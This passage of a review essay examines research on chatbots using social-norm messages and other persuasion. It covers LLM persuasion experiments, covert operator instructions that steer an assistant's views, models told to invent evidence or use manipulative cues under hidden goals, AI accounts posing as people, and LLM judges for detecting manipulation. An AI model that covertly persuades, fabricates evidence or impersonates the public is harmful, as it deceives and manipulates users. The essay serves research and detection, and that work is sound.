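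Some of the instructions were hard to follow truthfully. A language model does not belong to any British community. The prompt also did not include a poll or tell the model where the user lived, so a figure for "local support" would often have been a guess. Models also had to defend whichever position the participant had drawn, whether or not most people held it, whereas a campaign that uses norm messages can choose an issue on which most people already agree with it.

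The models seem to have followed their prompts. Hackenburg and colleagues had GPT-4o rate 1,000 of the conversations, from 0 to 100, on how much they used each method. On average, conversations under each prompt scored highest on the method the prompt described. No human raters checked these scores, and a conversation that scored high for norms could also have contained many arguments.

None of the questions printed in the study's supplement measures the perceived norm, meaning how many other people participants think support the position. So we can't tell whether participants disbelieved what the model said about others, or believed it and didn't care. In the updating and conformity formulas, either k or λ could have been close to zero.

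### More claims but no more persuasion

Hackenburg and colleagues attribute most of the differences in persuasion between prompts to the amount of information in the conversation. They had GPT-4o count the checkable claims in each conversation, and its counts agreed closely with those of two professional fact-checkers on a sample of messages. Across the eight prompts, each additional claim was associated with 0.30 more points of persuasion.

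The norms prompt fits this pattern badly in one of the studies. Its expected advantage over the basic prompt is the number of extra claims multiplied by 0.30.

| Conversation | Claims, basic prompt | Claims, norms prompt | Expected advantage of norms prompt | Actual advantage (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1, first | 2.38 | 4.09 | +0.5 | +0.54 (0.46) |
| Study 1, second | 1.56 | 3.33 | +0.5 | +0.21 (0.39) |
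| Study 2 | 3.41 | 6.06 | +0.8 | +0.32 (0.52) |
| Study 3 | 4.33 | 11.95 | +2.3 | −0.91 (0.46) |

The first three rows are roughly as expected, but they are a weak test because the expected advantages are small. Their combined advantage is 0.34 points with a standard error of 0.26, which is compatible with both the expected 0.6 and zero.

In Study 3, the norms prompt added more than seven claims per conversation, but people were slightly less persuaded than with the basic prompt. This loss may be due to chance, because it only just reaches statistical significance and is one of 28 comparisons with the basic prompt. But chance is unlikely to explain why the expected gain of 2.3 is missing, since the upper end of the 95 per cent interval is zero.

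Part of the discrepancy comes from the basic prompt. A straight line fitted to the averages for the eight prompts in Study 3 shows persuasion rising by 0.26 points per claim. The basic prompt persuaded people about 1.4 points more than this line predicts, and the norms prompt about 1.4 points less. Deep canvassing also fell short, by 1.5 points. The number of claims is therefore only a loose guide to persuasion.

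Prompts that produced similar numbers of claims can be compared without relying on the line. In Study 3, models made 11.95 claims per conversation under the norms prompt, 12.39 under the mega prompt and 12.77 under the debate prompt. The mega and debate prompts were still more persuasive than the norms prompt, by 2.8 and 2.1 points respectively, so something other than the number of claims must account for the difference.

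The content of the claims may explain this. "Sixty per cent of people in Leeds support the scheme" and "The scheme cut waiting times by sixty per cent" each count as one checkable claim, but only the second is an argument. If people change their views mainly in response to arguments, norm messages would increase the number of claims without making the chatbot more persuasive. This would also explain why the problem is most visible in Study 3, where the norms prompt added the most claims.

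Participants may also have doubted the claims about other people. If a participant in Leeds had not mentioned the city, she would have had good reason to distrust a figure for her own area. Giving more such figures could have made a model less believable as the conversation went on.

Another possibility is that the models in Study 3 (GPT-4.5, Grok-3 and two versions of GPT-4o) used better ways to persuade when they weren't told to appeal to norms. That would fit the unexpectedly good result for the basic prompt. The models also did well under the mega prompt, which let them use norms but did not require it.

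Finally, some participants may have resisted because they resented being told what people like them thought. All of these explanations are compatible with the published averages, and several could be true at once. Sorting the claims into those about policies and those about people would help to decide between the explanations, but the researchers have not released the conversations, to protect participants' privacy.

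Hackenburg and colleagues also instructed one model, Llama 3.1 405B, to make up evidence whenever a falsehood would be more persuasive than the truth. The model was no more persuasive with this instruction than with the ordinary information prompt. This is at most weak evidence that inventing a norm would not help a chatbot persuade people, because the instruction was about evidence in general. It also increased the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, so the two versions differed very little.

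### Personal details and replies to doubts

The previous section left open whether a chatbot is more persuasive when it describes a group the user belongs to. Hackenburg and colleagues tested personalisation in several ways. In Study 1, half of the models received the participant's initial rating and written reasons for it. In the later studies, personalised models also received details such as age, gender, education, party and political leaning. The researchers also used such details when training models on persuasive conversations and when training a second model to pick the most promising of several possible replies.

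On average, personalisation added 0.43 points (95 per cent interval 0.22 to 0.64) to an effect of 8.5 points without it, and no method in any study added more than one point. A model that knows someone's age and party can say what "most Labour voters in their thirties" think, so we might expect a larger gain if citing the right reference group made persuasion much more effective in general.

However, this is an average over all the prompts, and most of them were not about norms. With eight equally common prompts, if personalisation helped only in norms conversations, an average gain of 0.43 points would mean a gain of about 3.4 points in those conversations. Nothing in the results suggests such an extreme pattern, but a more moderate version would be consistent with the average. The models also lacked some of the details that matter most for norm messages, such as the user's workplace and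 home town.

Conversation made more difference than personal details. A 200-word message by GPT-4o moved views by 6.1 points, and a conversation with the same model moved them by 2.9 points more. For GPT-4.5, the message moved views by 6.9 points and the conversation added 3.6. A month later, 36 to 42 per cent of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained. Conversation could also strengthen a norm message, but these figures also combine all the prompts, and the advantage of conversation may come mostly from answering objections with arguments.

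### From opinions to petitions

All the results so far concern what people said they thought. Campaigners often want people to act, and methods that change opinions may not prompt action. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, which reports two experiments with 14,779 UK adults. Participants discussed one of several real petitions with a model, on topics such as nuclear disarmament and the treatment of pigs. They could then sign it on a separate website with their name and email address. Only people who completed the form counted as having signed.

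In the first experiment, with 8,000 participants, talking to a chatbot that tried to persuade them raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points, compared with a group that discussed a neutral subject such as recycling or antibiotics. In the second, with 9,950 participants and newer models including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the increase was 19.7 points.

The information prompt, which had worked best on opinions in the earlier project, had no advantage in getting people to sign the petition. In the first experiment, it had nearly three times as much effect on support for the petition as a varied set of other prompts, but about the same effect on signing. In the second experiment, which compared eight methods, it had the smallest effect on signing, at 16.2 points. A prompt that let the model combine the other seven methods had the largest, at 23.7 points.

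The researchers found no correlation between a condition's effect on opinions and its effect on signing (0.05 across 15 conditions in the first experiment and 0.18 across the eight methods in the second). These estimates are imprecise because there were so few conditions. The 95 per cent interval for the second runs from about −0.6 to 0.8, so a strong relationship remains possible. The reversal for the information prompt, seen in experiments with thousands of participants, is better evidence that opinions and actions respond to different things.

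The chatbots changed opinions mainly among participants who did not already support the petition, and increased signing mainly among those who did. A supporter who has not signed already believes in the cause, but being told that people like her usually sign might still persuade her to do so, even if the same message would leave an opponent's opinion unchanged. The null result for the norms prompt may therefore not carry over to behaviour.

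The petition experiments cannot confirm this, because none of their eight methods was based on norms. Seven were single methods: arousing emotion, having people plan when and how to act, encouraging them to see themselves as someone who acts on their values, building up commitments step by step, having people imagine later regret, giving information about the issue, and showing what one person's action can achieve. The eighth, a combined prompt, drew only on these seven. The first experiment also used 200 randomly generated prompts, some of which may have involved norms, but the main results treat them as a single condition.

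The eight methods differed by only 7.5 points in their effect on signing, so a norms prompt might well have fallen within the same range. But because the comparison group talked about something else, that result would mostly show that talking about a petition for several minutes leads people to sign it. In the climate-advocacy megastudy, which did not use chatbots, a norm-message condition had no clear effect on petition signing. News that thousands have already signed could also lead a supporter to think that the petition doesn't need her, as happened with the party canvassers.

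Signing also took little effort. The researchers paid people to take the survey, whereas in ordinary life someone can close the chat before a norm message appears.

### Norm framings in a health chatbot

The political experiments let the models say whatever they liked. Wadhwa and colleagues did the opposite and kept the content fixed. In *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (Wadhwa, Vashistha and Jain, 2026), they worked with 61 community health workers in rural Rajasthan. These workers, known as ASHAs, are mostly women from the villages they serve, and they support mothers and newborn babies with limited training and supervision. All of them compared four versions of a WhatsApp chatbot that gave the same health advice:

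- The neutral version gave the advice without mentioning anyone else.
- The descriptive version said what other ASHAs often do.
- The narrative version told stories about other ASHAs.
- The authority version used the formal voice of the health department.

Only the descriptive version is a plain descriptive norm message. The narrative version relies on testimonials, and the authority version combines an injunctive norm with the department's official standing.

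The ASHAs liked the narrative version best, the descriptive version less, and the authority version least. They also judged advice in different scenarios, some of it wrong, and with the narrative version they often trusted even the wrong advice. The formal tone of the authority version made them more likely to pause, check, and reject advice that did not seem right. These differences were larger in scenarios where official guidance clashed with village conditions.

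Every version gave the same advice, so the differences are more likely to be due to the framing than they would be in a free conversation. The study also shows that a framing people like can make them less careful. An ASHA who follows wrong advice because a colleague in a story followed it could miss a dangerous complication of pregnancy.

The study is less useful as a test of descriptive norms. Its clearest findings concern the stories and the official voice, which differ from the neutral version in more than the norm they convey. A story, for example, is warmer and more vivid than a plain instruction. The study also measured preference and trust in prepared scenarios, not what the ASHAs later did in their villages.

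Trials of norm messages in texts and posters have found little or no average effect. Wadhwa and colleagues suggest that such messages may work better in chatbots, because a chatbot can seem like a peer speaking to the user personally. The British results do not support this for political opinions, since trying to establish a shared community with the user did not make those models more persuasive. But the two findings could both be right, because a health worker who is unsure what to do has more reason to consult her peers than a voter with a settled view.

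### Simulated peers

Several AI agents in the same chat can act as a group for the user to watch, so a chatbot doesn't have to describe one. Each agent takes the place of another person and agrees with the others, as Asch's accomplices did. In *Multi-Agent Systems Shape Social Norms for Prosocial Behavior Change* (Feng, Song and colleagues, 2025), 29 people talked with five such agents about donating to the charity Save the Children. Each participant chose how much of a $5 payment to donate, both before and after the discussion.

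The researchers varied who the agents appeared to be. One group of participants met agents that resembled them in ethnicity, gender, age and occupation, with matching portraits. The other group met agents with different, randomly chosen identities. Both groups knew that the agents were not real people.

| | Similar agents | Different agents |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 13 | 16 |
| Average donation before the discussion | $0.23 | $0.16 |
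| Average donation after it | $1.04 | $0.38 |
| Participants who increased their donation | 8 | 4 |

People who met similar agents also perceived stronger norms of giving. They rated donating as more common in the group than people who met different agents did, by about 1.3 standard deviations, and the difference was even larger for ratings of how much the group approved of donating. They also reported more pressure from the group.

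These differences are large, but the study was very small. Feng and colleagues report that the gap between eight of 13 people and four of 16 is statistically significant. Fisher's exact test, which is more reliable for groups this small, gives a probability of about 7 per cent that a gap at least this large would arise by chance, just above the usual limit of 5 per cent. The donations also varied widely, so a few generous people could have strongly influenced the averages.

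We also can't tell from the study how much the presence of a group matters. Every participant talked to five agents, with no comparison group that discussed the charity with a single chatbot or made the choice twice without a discussion. The agents also gave reasons to donate, using scripts from earlier research and replies by GPT-4. Participants might have given more because the reasons were good, because they had spent longer thinking about children in need, or because everyone in the chat agreed. One participant mentioned both the agents' good points and their unanimous decision.

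The comparison between similar and different agents is more informative, since both groups heard persuasive reasons for the same cause. If the reasons were equally good, the larger increase with similar agents was probably due to the agents' apparent identity. But GPT-4 adapted its replies to each participant, so the two groups did not hear exactly the same thing.

The study also bears on Deutsch and Gerard's doubt that a machine could exert normative influence directly. Four of the 29 participants, two in each group, wrote that they had felt pressured to donate. One who met similar agents explained, "I felt if others are doing it, I should do the same," although the "others" were programs with no money to give. Some people can evidently feel pressure from a group they know is artificial, but four written comments are too few to show how common this is.

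The same researchers designed all five agents to encourage donations, so the agents were certain to agree, and their agreement should have counted as one opinion at most. A designer could exploit correlation neglect by adding more agents at almost no cost. Researchers would have to vary the number of agents to find out whether the pressure levels off at about three, as it did with Asch's human opponents.

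### Separating the norm message from the arguments

None of these experiments compares the same chatbot conversation with and without a norm message. The carbon-tax experiment described earlier has a suitable design, since its four groups saw a norm message, an explanation, both or neither. In a chatbot version, the model could give everyone the same arguments in the same order and tell a random half what a real poll had found. Participants would estimate the level of support before and after the conversation, to show whether the message changed the perceived norm. Asking them to sign a petition or donate at the end would show whether it also changed their behaviour.

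Such a trial would have to be large. In the second conversation of Study 1, Hackenburg and colleagues had about 3,200 people for each prompt, and the difference between the norms prompt and the basic one had a standard error of 0.39 points. If answers varied as much in the new trial, it would need about 3,800 people in each of two groups to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a one-point difference, and four times as many for a half-point difference.

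## Norm statements that users did not ask for

In the British experiments, researchers chose the subject that participants discussed. Outside a study, people can encounter statements about what others think while using a chatbot to plan a trip or fix a spreadsheet. The company that runs the chatbot may have instructed it to insert such statements. The model may also produce them without being told to, when it comforts a user or summarises other people's opinions. On social media, AI accounts can pose as members of the public, so that readers infer a norm from what look like many people's opinions.

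### Hidden instructions from the operator

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what a hidden instruction can do in everyday use. They built their own chatbot platform and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. For four weeks, participants simply got used to the assistant. The researchers then divided 3,160 of them at random into three groups for eight weeks:

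- For 1,422 people, the assistant had a hidden instruction to argue against their existing view of universal basic income (UBI), a regular cash payment to everyone.
- Another 1,106 people used the same assistant without the instruction.
- The remaining 632 also used the ordinary assistant, but at the end they had one openly persuasive conversation about UBI.

Under the hidden instruction, the assistant had to watch for conversations about subjects such as jobs, money, taxes or automation, and add one or two sentences for or against UBI. It was to do this at most once per conversation, and only if an opening came up. The researchers picked UBI because few Americans have firm opinions on it and it is relevant to many everyday subjects. They paid participants for each week in which they held at least ten conversations, on any subject.

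| | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One overt conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in views towards the side argued | 0.034 standard deviations | 0.36 standard deviations |
| Change in support for a payment of $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| Typical length of the sentences naming UBI, per conversation | 54 words | 212 words |
| Increase in ratings of the chatbot as "trying to persuade" | 0.13 standard deviations | 1.55 standard deviations |

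The overt conversation changed views about ten times as much as eight weeks of covert persuasion. The 95 per cent interval for the covert effect runs from very close to zero to 0.069, and its upper end is a fifth of the overt effect.

One reason is that many people never received the message. Velez and colleagues had expected nearly everyone with the modified assistant to come across UBI, but after five weeks only a third had. They then added an economics story to the daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page for users in all three groups. By the end, 60 per cent had come across UBI. The assistant raised it in only about 3.4 per cent of conversations.

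The 0.034 average includes the 40 per cent of users whose conversations never mentioned UBI. If the instruction had no effect on them, the whole change came from the other 60 per cent, and the effect per exposed user was 0.034/0.60, or about 0.057 standard deviations. This assumes that the instruction could change views only through conversations that mentioned UBI. That would be false if, for example, the instruction also changed how the assistant talked about taxes when it didn't name UBI. The calculation also assumes that the comparison groups were unexposed and that the people who answered the final survey were typical of everyone in the study.

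Velez and colleagues make a similar calculation with a stricter measure of exposure, counting only people with whom the assistant argued its assigned side. The instruction raised that share by 51 percentage points, and they get 0.068. Either figure is less than a fifth of the overt conversation's effect, so rarity explains only part of the gap.

Users with more exposure didn't change their views more. The third of users whose earlier chats had offered the most openings went on to have 1.87 persuasive conversations on average, compared with 0.78 for the third with the fewest. The researchers suggest that a passing mention is much less persuasive than a sustained conversation full of information. The effect may also fade quickly. It was 0.099 standard deviations among people whose conversations had offered an opening for UBI in the 24 hours before the final survey, and 0.059 among those with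 an opening in the previous seven days. But people who talk about money the day before a survey may differ from the rest in other ways, so this is only weak evidence of fading.

Users with the modified assistant rated it slightly more biased and slightly more inclined to persuade than other users rated theirs, by about 0.13 points on a five-point scale. They were also a little less willing to recommend it or keep using it, although they trusted it about as much as the others did and sent about as many messages. These averages don't show how many individuals recognized what the assistant was doing. The consent form had warned everyone that they might encounter persuasive information, which could have made them more alert than ordinary customers.

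The hidden instruction was to give "the case for" or "the case against" UBI, with no mention of what other people think. The experiment therefore did not test norm messages, though it does limit what anyone can claim about covert influence by chatbots. Anyone who expects a hidden norm instruction to be powerful has to explain why it would work so much better than hidden arguments did.

Brevity is one possible reason. "Most people your age support a basic income" takes eight words, while the assistant's sentences about UBI typically came to 54, partly because it had to explain the policy before naming it. A remark that short might fit into more conversations and attract less notice, but the conversation still has to be on a related topic. In May 2025, the chatbot Grok caused a public embarrassment by inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball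 and sinus treatments. A remark about what most people think of South Africa would have looked just as odd there. On the researchers' platform, economic problems came up in only 1.8 per cent of conversations, immigration in 0.3 per cent and abortion in 0.04 per cent.

Operators have far more openings for norm statements when they want to influence the choice the user came to ask about. An employee who asks about the share plan has already raised the subject, so "most people at your stage have signed up" fits into the answer. The UBI experiment provides little evidence about such cases. A trial of hidden norm messages on a political subject would be expensive, because reliably detecting an effect of 0.034 with the UBI experiment's design and precision would take about 5,600 people in the final survey instead of 2,566.

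The same platform did produce one result about a perceived norm, which shows that arguments can change such norms as a by-product. In July 2026, before the UBI experiment, the researchers paid users to discuss social media and mental health with the assistant. They instructed it to tell some users that social media is good for mental health and to give others a balanced account. Users who heard only the favourable case became less likely to agree that "Scientists agree that social media is harmful for mental health", by 0.19 standard deviations. Eight weeks later the difference was still about 0.1, though by the last survey it was no longer clear. The instruction did not ask for claims about what scientists think, but it did tell the assistant to draw on research that found small, null or positive effects. Some users apparently concluded from this that scientists were less united than they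 had thought.

### Reassurance

Chatbots often comfort people by telling them that their feelings are common, as they did in the transcripts in *Generative Confidants*. Studies of emotional support usually count such statements together with other kinds of comfort, so it is hard to say how often chatbots make them.

*AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to counting these statements. The researchers collected six models' replies to Reddit posts from people seeking support and sorted the phrases into ten tactics. One tactic, validation, includes both "Everyone has feelings like this" and "You're not overreacting", but only the first describes other people. Validation appeared in 89 to 96 per cent of replies, depending on the model, so reassurance that everyone feels this way can be no more common than that and could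 be much rarer.

Validation is less common in longer conversations than in single answers to forum posts. *Auditing Support Strategies in LLMs through Grounded Multi-Turn Social Simulation* (2026) examined 3,170 replies by AI assistants in simulated conversations and found validation in 55.7 per cent. This may be because a single answer has to include both comfort and advice, whereas an assistant in a conversation can offer comfort in one turn and advice in the next.

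People who comfort each other can mention a similar experience of their own instead of describing what others think or do. Gueorguieva and colleagues found that 68 per cent of the highly rated Reddit replies in their sample did this. The human writers they hired for an earlier comparison did it in 17 per cent of replies, and the three models in that comparison never did. "I've had that happen to me before too" is a testimonial, and its writer can answer questions about what happened next. A model has no such experience to report, so a statement about people in general may be the closest it can offer.

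*HEART* (2026) compared people and models across 300 emotional-support dialogues. The models relied on a narrower set of strategies than people did, mainly reassurance, acknowledgement and encouragement. When the person seeking help was angry or sceptical, models tended to repeat the reassurance, while people were more likely to name the tension or set a limit. Human raters still preferred the model's reply in 47 per cent of comparisons and the person's in 36 per cent, so a developer that trains its chatbot on users' preferences has little reason to discourage this kind of comfort.

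Much of this reassurance is probably true, and it can help someone who believes that nobody else finds a new job frightening. But a worry is not more or less justified because many people share it. Suppose the employee has joined the share plan, is paying in more than she can afford, and tells the chatbot that she lies awake over it. If the chatbot replies that "many people feel nervous at first", it may be right, but it may also persuade her to ignore a good reason for paying in less.

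A conversation with a chatbot can also change what users believe about other people, even when no one has asked the chatbot to mention other people. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) studied whether chatbots that agree with their users push them further in the direction they were already leaning. The 1,510 American participants each made ten decisions, such as how much of $3 to send to a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning. For some of the decisions, they then discussed the problem with a chatbot for about three minutes. After deciding, they guessed what share of the other participants had chosen above a certain level, and could earn a small bonus for an accurate guess.

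Among people who had leaned in opposite directions, the ordinary version of the chatbot narrowed the gap between their guesses about what others would choose by 0.11 standard deviations, compared with having no conversation. Conlon and Schwardmann take this as a sign that participants treated the chat as informative about others' choices. But participants' own decisions had also moved closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations, and they may have assumed that others would decide as they did. The result shows that a chatbot can shift a perceived norm even if an audit of its replies finds no norm messages. It does not isolate the effect of anything the chatbot said about other people, and a narrower gap does not mean that the guesses were more accurate.

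### Summaries and rewrites of other people's opinions

Online shoppers who read an AI summary instead of the reviews themselves depend on the model for their idea of what other buyers thought. Computer scientists at the University of California San Diego tested how far such summaries can mislead. The models changed the sentiment of the text they were summarising in 26.5 per cent of cases, according to the university's news release, *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* The researchers then had 70 people read either original reviews of products such as headsets and radios or AI summaries of those reviews. Those who read the summaries said they would buy the product in 84 per cent of cases, compared with 52 per cent for those who read the originals.

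The difference in buying was 32 percentage points, which made buying 62 per cent more likely, not 32 per cent as the news release states. But the researchers deliberately picked examples with extreme changes, such as a negative review that became a positive summary, so the figure does not apply to typical summaries.

Such examples were unusual in an earlier version of the study, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025). Four models summarised 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics, and only 1.4 to 2.2 per cent of the summaries turned a negative review into a positive one. If such a change happens in 2 per cent of summaries and raises buying by 32 points each time, the average increase across all summaries is only about 0.6 points.

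The most common change was from positive to neutral, which makes a product sound worse. Overall, three of the four models made reviews sound better about as often as worse. The fourth, Phi-3-mini, made them sound worse in 24 per cent of cases and better in 11 per cent. All the models in both versions of the study are small or old by the standards of late 2026, and current models may make fewer mistakes.

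Each of these summaries covered a single review, so an error misrepresents one buyer. A summary that begins "Customers say" combines hundreds of reviews and is a norm message in the full sense. Combining reviews would cancel out errors that run in both directions, but not a consistent bias in one direction like Phi-3-mini's. The published version, *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025), reports that summaries gave too much weight to the beginning of the text in about 10 per cent of cases. If models treat a long list of reviews the same way, combining them will also give the buyers at the top more weight than the rest.

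When people ask chatbots to write or polish their posts, AI can also change the opinions expressed before anyone reads or counts them. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) compared people's posts with versions written by models, and used a classifier to judge which side each one took. On whether to acknowledge climate change, almost all the changes were towards being in favour. GPT-5.6 Luna turned 14.9 per cent of opposing posts into supporting ones, and 0.6 per cent of supporting posts into opposing ones. For the small open model Ministral 3 8B, the figures were 50.1 and 3.5 per cent.

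If 60 of 100 people writing about climate change were in favour and 40 were against, and all of them used GPT-5.6 Luna, about six of the 40 would appear to have switched sides, but hardly any of the 60 would. Readers would then see 66 posts in favour, or 78 if everyone used Ministral. The majority would look larger than it is, even though no one had lied or used a fake account. The real distortion should be smaller, because not everyone uses AI to write, some people would notice that the draft had changed their meaning, and some of the apparent changes may be classifier errors. The distortion also varies by subject. On abortion, GPT-5.6 Luna changed 5.6 per cent of posts in one direction and 0.9 per cent in the other.

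### AI accounts that pose as the public

Because few people comment on anything, a small number of fake supporters can create a false majority. If 40 of 100 members of a forum support a proposal and all 100 post, it takes 50 fake supporters to make support look like 60 per cent (90 of 150). If only ten members post, four of them in favour, five fake supporters are enough (nine of 15). Readers can count the posts themselves, so nobody has to state a figure. If they believe what they see and act on it, the false majority may become a real one, as in Granovetter's crowd.

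False majorities of this kind predate today's language models. In 2017, the US Federal Communications Commission asked for public comments on net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic alike. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million of the more than 22 million comments were fake. The fake comments came from both sides, and one college student had used simple software to submit more than seven million of them. One person can therefore imitate a crowd, though this case doesn't show that the fake comments changed anyone's mind.

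In 2025, the moderators of the Reddit forum r/changemyview revealed that researchers from the University of Zurich had secretly run AI accounts there for several months, passing them off as people. Some accounts claimed to be a rape survivor or a trauma counsellor. But they argued with users one at a time and did not try to make an opinion look popular.

An AI account might still influence people after they realise it is artificial. *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks* (2025) describes an experiment on small social networks in which participants were at least partly aware that the AI account was artificial. Even so, 70 per cent of those who had one in their network followed it at least once, and more than half of those followed it in every round. The account was a single voice promoting accurate beliefs, so it resembles a trusted adviser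 more than a false crowd.

The large-scale version is still mainly a forecast. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), a group of 22 researchers, warn that groups of AI agents could coordinate by themselves, infiltrate communities and fabricate a consensus. They call the threat emerging and say its eventual impact is not settled. Their argument rests on what the separate technologies can already do, which makes the scenario plausible but doesn't show how many readers would be taken in.

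The word "swarm" can blur the difference between what has happened and what might happen. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), a paper on the risks for Africa, reserves the word for agents that maintain identities over time, share information, adapt to the responses they get and pursue a goal with some independence. This definition excludes ordinary botnets and sets of invented people whose posts are largely directed by a human operator.

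A reader of a forum thread may not be able to tell scripted supporters from independent AI agents, because fifty of either produce the same count. The difference matters when she replies. If she asks a supporter which town he lives in and how the proposal would affect him, a simple script cannot answer, but an AI agent can invent a street, a job and a neighbour who agrees.

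## Detecting norm-based influence

Detecting norm-based influence can mean finding a norm message in a conversation, or finding out whether the message changed what someone believed or did. The two need different evidence, because a message can be obvious and have no effect, or have an effect that nobody notices.

### Asking the user

The simplest method is to ask people what influenced them, but they may be poor judges of this. *Normative Social Influence is Underdetected* (Nolan, Schultz and colleagues, 2008) reports two studies of how well people recognise the influence of norms on their household energy use. In the first, the researchers telephoned 810 Californians and asked them to rate how important four reasons for saving energy were to them, from 1 to 4. Protecting the environment ranked highest, averaging 3.41, and the fact that many other people were trying to save energy ranked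 lowest, averaging 2.93.

The researchers also asked how often people thought their neighbours tried to save energy. Of the four beliefs they compared, this one had the strongest correlation with people's own reported efforts, at 0.45. The correlation was 0.23 for the belief that saving energy benefits society, 0.06 for the belief that it protects the environment and 0.03 for the belief that it saves money. However, people who save energy may assume that their neighbours do too, so the survey can't show that the neighbours influenced anyone.

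The second study was an experiment in San Marcos, where researchers had also tested the door notes described earlier. Each household received one of five kinds of door-handle sign suggesting ways to save energy. One version of the norm sign stated that 77 per cent of San Marcos residents often used fans instead of air conditioning, a figure from a real local survey. Three other kinds appealed to money, the environment or the good of society, and the fifth gave only the suggestion.

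Meter readings showed that over the first month, households with the norm sign used about 1.2 kilowatt-hours a day less than the average for the other groups. Yet when interviewers asked how much the signs had motivated them, these households gave the lowest average rating, 1.76 out of 4. Households with the environmental sign gave the highest, 2.07.

The evidence is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Only 46 households in the norm group had usable meter data, and a month later the difference in energy use was no longer statistically significant. Only the environmental group's rating was clearly higher than the norm group's. The groups that read about money or received only the suggestion gave ratings statistically indistinguishable from the norm group's. The cautious conclusion is that people who had read about their neighbours saved more energy for a while without feeling more motivated.

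Nolan and colleagues suspect that the households would have saved less if they had noticed the influence, because people often try to correct for influences they don't want. They did not test this.

A user can usually tell that a chatbot has mentioned other people, but these studies suggest she may not be able to tell how much the remark affected her. Asking her before and after the conversation what proportion of her colleagues she thinks have joined the share plan is therefore better than asking whether the chatbot influenced her. Self-reports may work better when the pressure is obvious, as it was to some of Asch's subjects and a few of the people who discussed donations with simulated peers.

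### Automated judges

A company with millions of users can have a language model read their conversations and label the ones that contain certain techniques. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) used this method to study Google DeepMind's model Gemini 3 Pro. The nine studies had 10,101 participants and covered public policy, finance and health in the UK, the US and India.

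Participants rated their view of a subject, discussed the subject with the model for at least five exchanges and rated their view again. They could then act on their view, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of their bonus. The researchers gave one version of the model a hidden goal and told it to pursue that goal with manipulative cues, which they call explicit steering. They gave another version a hidden goal without telling it to use the cues, and told it not to invent misinformation or deceive anyone. A comparison group read cards with one-sided arguments instead of talking to the model.

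The judge looked for eight cues in the policy conversations:

- appeals to fear
- appeals to guilt
- maligning an out-group ("othering")
- casting doubt on the user's environment, such as the news media
- casting doubt on the user's own perception
- false promises
- false urgency or scarcity
- social conformity pressure

Akbulut and colleagues define social conformity pressure as pressuring someone to conform to the norms of another person, a group or society at large. A count of this cue would miss some descriptive norm messages and include some statements that are not descriptive. For example, a judge might reasonably pass over "Of the 100 people in your department, 68 have joined" because it states a descriptive norm without applying obvious pressure. "Your colleagues will think less of you if you don't join" fits the definition but conveys an injunctive norm.

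The model used at least one of the eight cues in 30.3 per cent of its responses with explicit steering and in 8.8 per cent without it. Fear, othering and guilt were the most common. The researchers show the share for social conformity pressure only in a chart, without stating a percentage, but it cannot exceed those totals.

The version with explicit steering used cues more than three times as often but was hardly more persuasive on policy. The table gives the share of participants with each outcome. Only people who began neutral or on the model's side could strengthen their view, and only people who began on the other side could change sides.

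| Public policy | With explicit steering | Without it | One-sided cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses with at least one cue | 30.3% | 8.8% | not applicable |
| Participants who strengthened their view | 56% | 55% | 47% |
| Participants who changed sides | 49% | 46% | 31% |
| Participants who signed a petition | 40% | 39% | 34% |
| Participants who agreed to donate | 15% | 15% | 12% |

No difference between the two versions of the model is statistically significant. Participants also saw little difference between them. On a five-point scale, they rated the version with explicit steering 3.50 for balance and the other 3.70, and they found both equally helpful.

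The pattern was less clear in the other subjects, where explicit steering was more persuasive in three of eight comparisons, one in finance and two in health. The researchers did not count cues in those subjects because they had checked the judge only on policy conversations. The frequency of cues is therefore an unreliable guide to whether persuasion succeeds, though the study does not show that the cues never work.

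One possible reason is that both versions also gave arguments, which may account for most of the persuasion. Some cues may also put people off. In the policy conversations, appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in the model's direction, while othering and casting doubt on the user's environment were associated with more. These are only correlations, and the model may have appealed to fear when a participant was already resisting. Akbulut and colleagues don't mention an association in either direction for social conformity pressure when describing their results, and they excluded cues with 150 observations or fewer from their analysis.

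Errors by the judge could also hide a relationship. Its labels were right 94.8 per cent of the time on clear examples that outside experts had labelled. The researchers then tested it on harder responses, most of which an earlier version of the judge had flagged. It agreed with human raters on these responses only 57.3 per cent of the time, and the raters confirmed only about 70 per cent of the cues it found.

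The experts also labelled a small number of the harder cases. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. Alpha was 0.15 between the experts and the judge, and −0.046 between the experts and lay raters. Akbulut and colleagues take this as a sign that the judge is more stable than lay raters. But 0.15 is also close to chance, so it is doubtful that the experts and the judge were labelling the same thing in these cases. All these figures combine the eight cues, so the judge's accuracy on social conformity pressure alone is unknown.

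### How datasets treat appeals to others

A judge or classifier detects only what its instructions or training examples cover, and two well-known datasets largely leave out appeals to what others do. For one of them, *MentalManip*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024) collected 4,000 dialogues from film scripts and had students label them for mental manipulation. The 11 techniques they distinguish include denial, intimidation and playing the victim, but not appeals to what other people think or do. The closest is "persuasion or seduction", which covers charm, emotional appeals and even logical reasoning, so a classifier trained on this label could not tell a norm message from an argument.

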